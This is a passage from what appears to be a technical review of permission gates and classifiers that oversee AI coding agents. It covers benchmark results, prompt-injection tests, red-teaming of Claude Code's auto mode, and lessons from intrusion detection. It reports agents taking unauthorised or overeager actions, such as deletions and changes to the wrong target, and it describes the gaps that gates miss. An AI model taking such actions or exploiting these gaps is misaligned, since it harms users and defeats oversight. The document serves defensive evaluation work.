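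The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that the user's messages, the tool descriptions and the model itself are trustworthy. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded once FIDES enforced its policies, though the agent then completed fewer tasks. The benchmark's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, which the team reclassified after inspecting them. Such cases included actions that the policy permitted and changes to a text that neither redirected the agent nor leaked anything confidential. The team also labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't label its own data this way because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

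### Limiting each task's tool calls

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may give them. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent now needs tools for reading emails and posting messages.

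A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. A solver then compares the tool calls allowed by the new policy, A(P′), with those allowed by the current one, A(P). If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the update adds no permissions and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. In the example, adding the Slack tool needs approval, while restricting it to the user's own account does not. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model falls for it and proposes allowing that, the solver detects the expansion.

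Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls never grows without approval. It does not ensure that the first policy was narrow enough or that whoever approves an expansion chooses well. It also does not prevent harm from permitted calls, such as when planted text persuades a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantee relies on correct and complete policies, which people often fail to write.

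With Progent, the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that test, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The reduction therefore came from how well the model wrote policies, not from the guarantee. The first policy, without updates, lowered the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to review.

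### Broad rules and borrowed judgment

A rule about shell commands checks a command's text, but the harm depends on what the command does. Suppose a developer allows `python report.py`. The agent can rewrite `report.py` and run it again, and the rule still allows it because the command hasn't changed. Rule checkers have also parsed commands differently from the systems that then ran them. A sandbox limits a command's effects directly, so nobody has to predict them from the text.

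Users make the difficulty worse by writing very broad rules, such as those that let Claude Code run any shell command or anything in Python. In June 2026, 49.5% of its active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules allowing any shell command and 43% for rules allowing anything in Python. Its wording suggests that these are also percentages of all active users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they are percentages of the rule-writers, about half did. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

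Inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", even outside the sandbox. The researchers blame the interruptions, which make people look for a way to stop being asked.

Companies can ask a model to write better rules. AgentCore turns an administrator's plain-language description into Cedar rules, checks that the tools and fields they refer to exist, and uses a solver to find rules that allow everything or can never apply. A rule with a limit of $5,000 where the administrator meant $500 would pass all those checks. But the administrator can at least read the rule before it takes effect and could spot the model's mistake.

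A rule is harder to inspect if it depends on a model each time it runs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that policies can use the results of learned content filters as conditions. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows a rule that blocks a request if a model's confidence that the request contains violence exceeds 0.2. Cedar applies this threshold exactly, but a solver can't establish which requests the model will score above 0.2.

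*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured the errors in a related design. Users wrote rules about consequences, such as "never delete anything", and a language model labelled each tool with the consequences it could have, based on the tool's description. Three people had labelled the same tools by hand. In a simulation of "never" rules, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have stopped and blocked 4% of the others. When the user was asked about every label in which the model had low confidence, 11% of the tools that should have been stopped still got through, and 7% of the others were blocked or prompted an unnecessary question. These rates may be lower in ordinary use, because the evaluation set deliberately included ambiguous tools, but Yan did not test misleading descriptions written by an attacker.

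### When people write their own rules

Yan also tested whether such rules protect the people who write them. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

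The first group approved or refused every action. The second decided only on the ten actions that a model had referred to them, which included all seven excessive ones. The third wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Yan fixed the category of each action beforehand, so labelling errors could not affect the results.

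| | Approved every action | Model referred some actions | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than the first group's and 14.5 points lower than the second's, but only the first difference remained reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. They saw fewer prompts than the first group, but did not reliably save time once the time spent writing rules was included.

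The rules worked as written, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later. They approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. "Allow" rules let through another 15, while "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered, along with 11 actions that the tasks required. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only excessive actions, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", since they did not know in advance which actions were coming.

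The experiment doesn't show why people who had written rules approved more when asked. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, or they may have read "ask" as a sign that such actions were normally acceptable. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment, though the gap was somewhat larger among those assigned at random. The experiment involved no real money or messages. Because the model referred every excessive action to a person, it also didn't test a model that can approve such actions alone.

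### Can people fix a rule for good?

Defenders of written rules can accept all these failures and still argue that a flawed rule is easier to repair than a flawed model. When the company discovers that its policy lets an agent pay an unfamiliar account, it can change the policy, prove that the gap is closed, and list any other requests whose outcome changed. The repair lasts until someone edits the policy or the tool, and the company can repeat the proof after each policy edit.

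The effects of changing a model are harder to contain. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that Claude Code's classifier missed, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects. On a separate set of attacks, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The revision was a clear improvement overall, but Anthropic could find the new misses only by testing, and more testing might reveal others.

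The reply is strongest for errors in a rule's logic. Fixing one parsing gap doesn't show that there are no more, and a list of approved suppliers needs continual upkeep. Nobody reports a rule that allows all Python commands as a bug, because its author allowed them deliberately, to get fewer interruptions.

Adding a rule can fix a gap in the policy only if some fact separates the bad payments from the good ones. Suppose a thief takes over an approved supplier's mailbox and bills the company again for work it has already paid for, leaving the bank details unchanged. The supplier is familiar and the amount is normal. The company can write a rule against paying twice only if it records which invoice covered which job.

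## How often are model-based gates wrong?

To measure how often a model-based gate errs, people have to run it on actions that someone has already labelled harmless or dangerous, whereas they can find many of a written rule's errors by reading it. Harmless actions are easy to collect because agents produce them constantly. Dangerous ones are rare, so most tests rely on invented cases, and the measured miss rate depends heavily on which cases the testers invent.

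### Anthropic's first measurements

In March 2026, Anthropic published results from its own tests of auto mode on three sets of actions. It measured false blocks on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

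| | False blocks (10,000 real calls) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 artificial leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage released roughly 95% of the harmless calls that the first stage had flagged, cutting false blocks from about 850 to about 40. Without it, the gate would have stopped about one harmless call in 12. But the second stage also released about 11% of the flagged overeager actions and 4% of the flagged leaks.

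The 17% is the least certain of these figures. It corresponds to nine misses, and another 52 actions from the same source could easily have produced six or twelve. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true miss rates that fit such a result reasonably well. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96, Wilson's formula for the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

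For nine misses in 52 cases, this gives 19.6% ± 10.2%, or about 9% to 30%. Anthropic would need about 600 cases to narrow that to three points either way. The same formula puts the false-block rate between 0.3% and 0.5%, because that sample is so much larger. (The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs, which would make the interval approximate.)

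The formula accounts only for chance, not for differences between the sample and the actions people care about. Each of the 52 actions is in the sample because an employee or a later reviewer noticed it. If the actions nobody noticed were subtler, the classifier probably misses a larger share of them. The 1,000 generated leaks give a narrow interval, about 4% to 7%, but real leaks may look different.

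### OpenAI's measurements

Trębacz and colleagues tested Codex's Auto-review mostly on artificial cases, because OpenAI's own traffic contains few dangerous actions. Auto-review's recall, the share of dangerous cases it denies, was 90.3% for overeager actions, so it missed 9.7% of them.

For prompt injections, recall was 99.3% on attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% once the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say the reviewer let most of the added cases through because it judged them not serious enough, and that they often agreed with that judgment. Recall was 96.1% on the hard version of a benchmark called MonitoringBench, but the reviewer only had to deny one action in the agent's run. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases in any of these tests, so outsiders can't calculate confidence intervals.

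The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had also approved. The other 0.9% may not all have been false blocks, because users who approve nearly everything will have approved some bad requests too. The 0.9% also isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because the sample covers only requests to leave the sandbox, which are a small and unusually risky share of what Codex does.

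### Requests that leave the scope unclear

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in April, was the first independent test of auto mode. It introduced AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests for four routine jobs: deleting old branches of a project, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out files left over from builds. The kind of task the user wants done is always clear, but the requests vary in how precisely they identify the targets, how many things they could affect and how risky the setting is. Claude Code carried out the requests in auto mode, and the researchers classified each of the 253 actions that changed something.

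Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives the underlying counts, and together with the published rates they imply this breakdown:

| | Unauthorised actions | Let through | Authorised actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
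| Reached the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Skipped it as edits to project files | 51 | 51 | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The miss rate in the first row understates how poorly the classifier did. It blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it judged (27 of 91) and 32% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks a block gave the user almost no information about whether the action was authorised.

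The classifier seems to have reacted to how alarming an action looked. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request was narrowest and 77.6% when it was broadest. It blocked 9.2% of authorised actions in low-risk settings and 34.8% in high-risk ones. A Claude model labelled the actions and people checked its labels. Some of the "errors" may therefore be disagreements about what a vague request allowed, but there would have to be a great many of them to bring the miss rate down from 81% to 17%.

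Ji and colleagues nevertheless say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests used different workloads. AmPermBench deliberately places things the user wants changed next to similar things that the agent should leave alone. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, where such situations are presumably less common. If a share q of all dangerous actions resemble those in AmPermBench and the rest resemble Anthropic's, the overall miss rate is

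q × 81% + (1 − q) × 17%

That comes to 23% if q is 0.1 and 49% if q is 0.5. Neither study measured q, which will vary between users. A user who names the exact branch to delete should expect better protection than one who asks the agent to tidy up.

### Retests and real sessions

Anthropic has changed the classifier since those tests, partly because of a two-week pilot with Apollo Research. Apollo inserted artificial failures and attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the classifier would block them. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which revised the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on a separate set as well. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

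The combined figure could flatter the revision, since Anthropic had seen some of the attacks. If the old miss rate on the unseen set was also 12%, catching about half of those misses and losing about 2% of the earlier catches, as the new version did, would leave a miss rate of

12% × 0.5 + 88% × 0.02 ≈ 7.8%

So most of the improvement probably carries over to attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. But Anthropic's announcement gives no false-block rate for the revised version, and a classifier can always reduce its misses by blocking more.

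Anthropic also looked at harm in real use. In May and June 2026, its safety systems flagged some Claude Code sessions for review, and a model graded those from customers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

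This comparison supports auto mode less strongly than the ratio suggests. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the two modes may get flagged at different rates. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the percentages would mean about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto mode ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it examined in each group. Users also chose their own mode, so cautious people or simpler tasks may account for part of the gap. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids that problem by giving people and the classifier the same commands.

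### Danger is easier to recognise than consent

Anthropic found that in most of the overeager actions its first classifier missed, the classifier had identified the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, the user had made only a general request to clean up, or had approved one similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that fixed this without making the classifier worse overall.

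Models do much better when they don't have to judge consent. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 22 commercial models that return a probability instead of text, along with two general-purpose models. The models scored artificial tool calls against 23 rules, each describing something dangerous, such as permanently deleting data or reading passwords. A score of 0.5 or more on any rule would stop the call. The models saw the call but not the user's request.

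When the rules were one-sentence definitions, the eight leading models detected 85% to 90% of the violations. For each rule, they raised a false alarm on only 1.2% to 2.7% of the calls that didn't break it. But one false alarm is enough to interrupt a call, and there were 23 chances of one. If the false alarms were independent, with a rate f for each rule, the share of harmless calls interrupted would be

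1 − (1 − f)²³

or 24% to 47% for these models. They actually interrupted 12% to 32%, probably because the false alarms clustered on the same calls.

Beno then added examples of what each rule did and didn't cover. With them, one model, Jev 1.14, detected 98.2% of the violations, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 12 of 252 harmless calls, down from 77. On scenarios written later, it detected 95.6% of violations and interrupted 4 of 60 harmless calls. Beno's company, Agent Approve, sells a gate of this kind and chose Jev for it. Other models wrote and labelled the test cases using the same boundaries that the examples describe, so part of the gain comes from giving Jev the grading criteria. Still, stating a rule's boundaries takes little effort, and it reduced both missed violations and needless interruptions for nearly every model.

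Users often don't state such boundaries, and agents tend to guess them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 2,208 versions of 69 routine tasks, with no gate and nobody to ask for approval. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary. Software compared the state of the system before and after each run, so these results don't depend on a model's judgment. Vague descriptions of the target caused most of the wrong choices, and the agents were barely more hesitant when there were signs that a mistake would affect shared or live systems. Vague requests therefore lead to more unauthorised actions and make those actions harder for a gate to recognise.

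Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, asked a stricter question: does a gate allow calls that the task doesn't need? The researchers, from two American universities and Microsoft, took the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo and generated thousands of unnecessary calls for them. For example, if the task is to update the user's rent payment, checking the account balance is unnecessary, and so is changing a different payment. Each unnecessary call has a weight w, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. A gate's score is its "leakage":

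leakage = (total w of the unnecessary calls it allows) / (total w of all the unnecessary calls)

A gate that allows an unnecessary balance check and blocks an unauthorised transfer has a leakage of 1/28, or about 4%.

Auto mode's leakage was 30%, compared with 8% to 11% for four other defences using the same model, including Progent and CaMeL. Leakage was 36% with a simple list of the tools each task needs and no limits on how the agent uses them. But auto mode refused only 1.3% to 2.5% of the optional, legitimate calls that all five defences were tested on, while the other four refused 5% to 32%. It also lowered the agent's task completion rate by only about three percentage points.

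Auto mode's designers wanted to stop harmful actions, not unnecessary ones, so letting an agent check a balance is hardly a mistake. More seriously, auto mode would have allowed every call needed for 74 of the 581 planted attacks. However, Sharma and colleagues presented each call without the steps that would normally precede it, so the classifier had less context than in ordinary use. When they repeated the test with identical inputs, about one verdict in 20 changed.

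### Actions the gate never judges

In AmPermBench, 51 of the 115 misses were edits to project files. A better classifier would not have caught any of them, because such edits normally skip the classifier on the grounds that developers can inspect and undo them. But some of the files in the benchmark recorded the state of a system, so changing them had the same effect as running a command. Agents often edited these files when the usual command-line tool wasn't available, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions in the file-clearing tasks. The problem may be rarer on a computer that has the tools the test environment lacked.

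Codex's recall figures have a similar limit. OpenAI notes that Auto-review "only evaluates actions that ask to cross a boundary", so the figures exclude any harm the agent can do inside the sandbox.

A gate can also receive only part of an action. When Beno truncated calls to 16 kilobytes, detection rates fell by 9 to 39 percentage points for 19 of 21 models. Only 20 calls were long enough to be truncated, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But ten models all fell from 100% to 65.2%, which suggests that the removed text contained the evidence of the missed violations and that changing models would not have helped.

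Additional material shown to the gate can include planted instructions, and it makes decisions slower and more expensive. For these reasons, Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists what a monitor should see among the main questions raised by its pilot. Another question is when the monitor should step in. A gate that stops a risky change as soon as the agent writes it will block many changes that would never have caused harm, while one that waits until the agent runs or publishes the change has fewer chances to catch it.

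### Running the command first

Sometimes a gate can't predict what a command will do even when it receives the whole command. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The `make` tool looks up the meaning of "clean" in a project file called the Makefile, so the same command could delete only the build folder in one workspace but delete the source code and the project's history in another.

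*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate called CAPER that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to allow it. CAPER first saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works, and disables the network. It then runs the command and records which files the command reads and changes and which connections it attempts. Software condenses this record, typically about 60 kilobytes, into a report of about one kilobyte, which a language model compares with the user's request. If the model approves, the agent receives the command's output and the changes stay. Otherwise, CAPER restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

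The Singapore Management University team compared CAPER with six existing systems on two benchmarks. The first, SABER, has 682 coding tasks in which carelessly carrying out a reasonable request would cause harm. The second, YoloFS-Ext, is the team's extension of an existing benchmark. In its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the command in the twin is a false block.

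| System | What it judges | SABER tasks harmed | YoloFS-Ext tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Nothing | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | Command text, mainly by fixed rules | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | Request, history and action | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Request and command | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | Request and command | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% |
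| YoloFS | Nothing, but shows the agent its file changes afterwards | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | User messages and tool calls | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER | Dialogue, command and observed effects | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

These are shares of tasks that ended in harm, so they aren't directly comparable with miss rates for single actions. Qwen3Guard got a perfect score on the safe twins only because it blocked nothing on that benchmark.

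The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so the auto mode row doesn't describe the product Anthropic sells. But CAPER used the same model, so the comparison is a fair test of whether seeing the effects helps. When Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier inside Claude Code with CAPER and kept everything else the same, harm fell from 14.8% of tasks to 10.0% on SABER and from 62.7% to 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext.

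Removing the report of effects from CAPER's approver raised harm on YoloFS-Ext from 7.8% to 17.6% and false blocks from 1.0% of the safe twins to 61.8%. Without the report, the approver blocked most unfamiliar tools, including harmless ones. Having a model predict the effects instead reduced harm to 3.9% but left false blocks at 61.8%. Compared with having no report, observing the effects reduced both kinds of error, whereas moving a threshold can only reduce one by increasing the other.

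Showing the effects to the agent itself worked less well. With YoloFS, the agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and three of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Some mistakes, such as sending a password to an outsider, also can't be undone.

YoloFS-Ext favours CAPER because the harm in its tasks is hidden in the place CAPER checks. SABER is a more neutral test, and CAPER's advantage there is smaller. The advantage disappears for tasks that risk destroying data, where 14.3% ended in harm with CAPER and 13.0% with auto mode. Those groups are small, but one possible reason is that the approver still has to decide whether the user wanted the data deleted, which can't be determined from a list of deleted files. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows how CAPER works.

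CAPER covers only shell commands and can restore only what is inside the container. It couldn't try out the invoice agent's $1,800 payment, because restoring a snapshot doesn't bring money back from another bank. The researchers suggest sending outside requests to a stand-in that records them and returns placeholder replies. The approver could then see the amount and the account before any money moved, but still wouldn't know whether the invoice was genuine.

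## What does intrusion detection teach about blocking rare events?

Intrusion detection software watches a computer system or network for signs of an attack. Like an agent gate, it has to find a few dangerous events among many harmless ones. Researchers have worked on it since about 1980. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) describes the main methods. Signature detection looks for written patterns of known attacks, such as an email attachment named "freepics.exe". Anomaly detection learns a profile of normal activity and flags departures from it. If an attacker renames the attachment "freepics2.exe", the signature no longer matches, but an anomaly detector may flag an infected computer for sending far more email than usual.

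### Accurate detectors, false alarms

A detector can be very accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small site that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which belong to intrusions. Suppose a detector catches both and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000. It then raises an average of three alarms a day, one of them false. If it instead raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day along with the two true ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are true.

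Bayes' rule gives the general result. If I is an intrusion and A is an alarm, the probability that an alarm is true is

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

For the better detector, this is 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001), or about two-thirds. The same rule is easier to read as odds:

odds that an alarm is true = [P(I) / P(not I)] × [P(A | I) / P(A | not I)]

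The first bracket is the base rate, here about 1 to 50,000. The second is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and it must reach about 50,000 for an alarm to be as likely true as false. Improving the detection rate helps little, since raising it from 70% to 100% increases the share of true alarms only from 58% to 67%. The false-alarm rate matters more because it can vary by factors of thousands.

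Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests and found that the anomaly detectors' false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high. The best signature detector came close to meeting the requirement, but signature detectors did much worse on attacks that were new to them. Axelsson admits that the base rate is a subjective estimate.

The base rate for agents is also uncertain, so this calculation assumes that 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the error rates Anthropic measured in March (17% of dangerous actions missed and 0.4% of harmless ones blocked), a gate would catch about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions and block about 40 harmless ones, so about one block in six would be correct.

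| Dangerous actions per 10,000 (assumed) | Caught | Missed | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of the assumption. Its reviewer denied seven actions out of 10,000. If all seven denials were correct and the reviewer caught 90% of the dangerous actions it reviewed, it reviewed about eight dangerous actions. The true number may be higher, because this estimate leaves out dangerous actions inside the sandbox and the reviewer may catch a smaller share of real dangers than of the artificial ones in OpenAI's tests.

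The number of blocks alone is therefore weak evidence of how much danger a gate prevents. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. At the assumed base rate, five in six of those blocks would be false alarms.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model that looks for malicious commands. It produced far more false alarms than the researchers expected, which they attributed to the low base rate of malicious commands. They chose to have analysts sift through false alarms rather than risk missing attacks. That choice is harder for a gate, because the agent's work waits while an analyst decides.

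### Why anomaly detection rarely left the laboratory

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators rarely used the many anomaly detectors that researchers had built, when machine learning had succeeded at tasks such as filtering spam and recommending products. Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new. An anomaly detector learns from normal traffic and flags whatever doesn't fit. This works only in a closed world, where the training data covers everything normal.

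Real networks are more varied than that. Traffic can swing widely within hours when nothing is wrong, and people keep installing new software. NIST's guide gives the example of a maintenance job that transfers large files once a month. If the detector's training period didn't include the job, the next transfer looks like an attack.

Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a false alarm can take up an analyst's time, and a single missed intrusion can compromise a network. Even when an alarm is correct, the analyst may not know what to do, because unusual traffic from a computer could mean a break-in, an employee breaking a rule, or a new program. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. They still saw uses for machine learning, but advised researchers to aim each detector at a narrow,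 well-understood kind of attack.

Their argument applies most directly to agent scores that measure unusual behaviour, such as Microsoft Entra's ratings based on how often an agent signs in. Claude Code's classifier instead compares an action with written descriptions of danger and with what the user asked for. It therefore doesn't need a complete picture of normal work, and it can name the rule that an action seems to break. It still has to handle varied requests, including ones that leave the user's consent unclear.

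### What has changed since

Learned detectors that do well on benchmarks can still fail on live traffic. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) tested a learned detector beside Suricata, a widely used program that applies written rules. The learned detector did well on its benchmark but hardly responded to live traffic in the researchers' laboratory, where Suricata did most of the useful detection. The researchers propose retraining the learned detector on local traffic. This is one experiment, but *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) also describes a persistent gap between academic prototypes and production systems.

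Learning has worked better when applied to alerts that other detectors have already raised. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) tested such a model at a company with more than 50,000 employees. It found all 592 attacks and raised two false alarms. The earlier detectors had presumably filtered out most harmless activity, so the base rate of attacks was much higher among the alerts than in the raw activity.

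Auto mode's first stage also raises the base rate for its second. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the first stage flags about 9 of them and 850 harmless ones. About 1.1% of the actions that reach the second stage are then dangerous, eleven times the original rate.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) examines how analysts in security operations centres, the teams that handle an organisation's alarms, think about false alarms. The analysts distinguish plain false alarms from "benign triggers", in which the detector correctly finds what it was looking for but the activity has a legitimate explanation, such as a company testing its own defences. If an agent gate blocks a force-push that the user explicitly asked for, that is a benign trigger, and making the gate better at recognising force-pushes would not prevent the false block.

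Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), add a category for attempted attacks that failed. They worked with the operations centre of a supercomputing facility, whose network monitor produced 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022. The facility's reports for 2002 to 2022 list 227 true attacks. Even if all 227 had happened between 2018 and 2022, there would have been about 500,000 alerts per attack.

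*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) treats the findings of Axelsson and of Sommer and Paxson as reasons to move to detectors that look up relevant information and reason about it. As its title suggests, attackers may be able to tamper with what such a detector reads.

### Alerting or blocking

Intrusion detection has had a similar dispute over whether a score should advise or decide. A detection system raises an alarm and leaves the response to people, while a prevention system can also act, for instance by cutting a connection or blocking the sender's address. According to NIST's guide, this is the only difference between the two. Administrators can usually turn a prevention system into a detection system by switching off its ability to block.

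An intrusion prevention system normally only adds restrictions. It can block traffic that the firewall's rules allow, but it doesn't let forbidden traffic through when that traffic looks harmless. Experience with intrusion detection is therefore more useful for judging the harm from false blocks than for judging the harm from attacks missed by a gate that can grant permission.

NIST's guide describes products that let administrators turn blocking on or off for each kind of alert. Some have a simulation mode that only records what the system would have blocked. The guide recommends starting with a few sensors and no blocking, because new installations tend to raise many false alarms until someone adjusts them. NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but never finalised it, so the 2007 edition still stands.

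The guide associates automatic blocking with blacklists of specific addresses, files or programs already linked to malicious activity. It doesn't rule out blocking on anomalies, but warns that analysts often can't work out why an anomaly detector raised an alarm or whether the alarm is correct. That makes it hard to decide which anomalies are safe to block.

The trade magazine Network Computing advised operators to test a signature for false alarms before letting it block anything, rather than trust a vendor's claim that false alarms are rare, because every organisation's traffic is different. It also warned against blocking an address because of certain kinds of traffic, such as those whose sender is easy to forge, because an attacker could pose as a customer and get the customer locked out.

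Whether a detection should be allowed to block, even one from a written rule, depends on how often it is right on the organisation's own traffic, and narrow rules often do better on this measure. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that many detection rules create unnecessary work for analysts, especially rules that look for an indirect sign of an attack or don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Rules that match a general characteristic, written in the hope of catching more attacks, also create more work than specific ones. Applying better design principles at one operations centre reduced the workload without reducing coverage.

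### When a block is worth its cost

Whether 40 false blocks are too many depends on what they cost compared with the misses they help to avoid. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows how to turn those costs into a threshold. Let p be the probability that an action is dangerous, B the cost of a false block and M the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the action has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, and allowing it has an expected cost of pM. Blocking is cheaper when

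pM > (1 − p)B

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + M)

If missing a harmful action is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold for blocking is a 1% probability of harm. About 99 of every 100 actions that score just above it are harmless, but blocking all 100 is still better than allowing them. Elkan similarly argues that a bank may reasonably refuse a large credit card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

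The threshold should also change with the amount at stake. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20, because it annoys the customer. Approving a payment of x dollars loses x if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of x if it is legitimate. The threshold works out as

(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

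The threshold is about 15% for a $100 payment, 3% for $1,800 and 2% for $18,000. If a bank with these costs used a 5% threshold for every payment, it would refuse too many small payments and approve too many large ones.

These formulas need calibrated probabilities, and a score is calibrated only for a particular base rate. Suppose a model is trained on actions, half of them dangerous, and gives a new action a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one action in 1,000 is dangerous in actual use, the odds shrink by a factor of 999, and the correct probability is about 0.9%. Elkan proves a general version of this correction. The correction assumes that only the proportions have changed, and that dangerous and harmless actions each look the same as in training.

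### What a cheap retry changes

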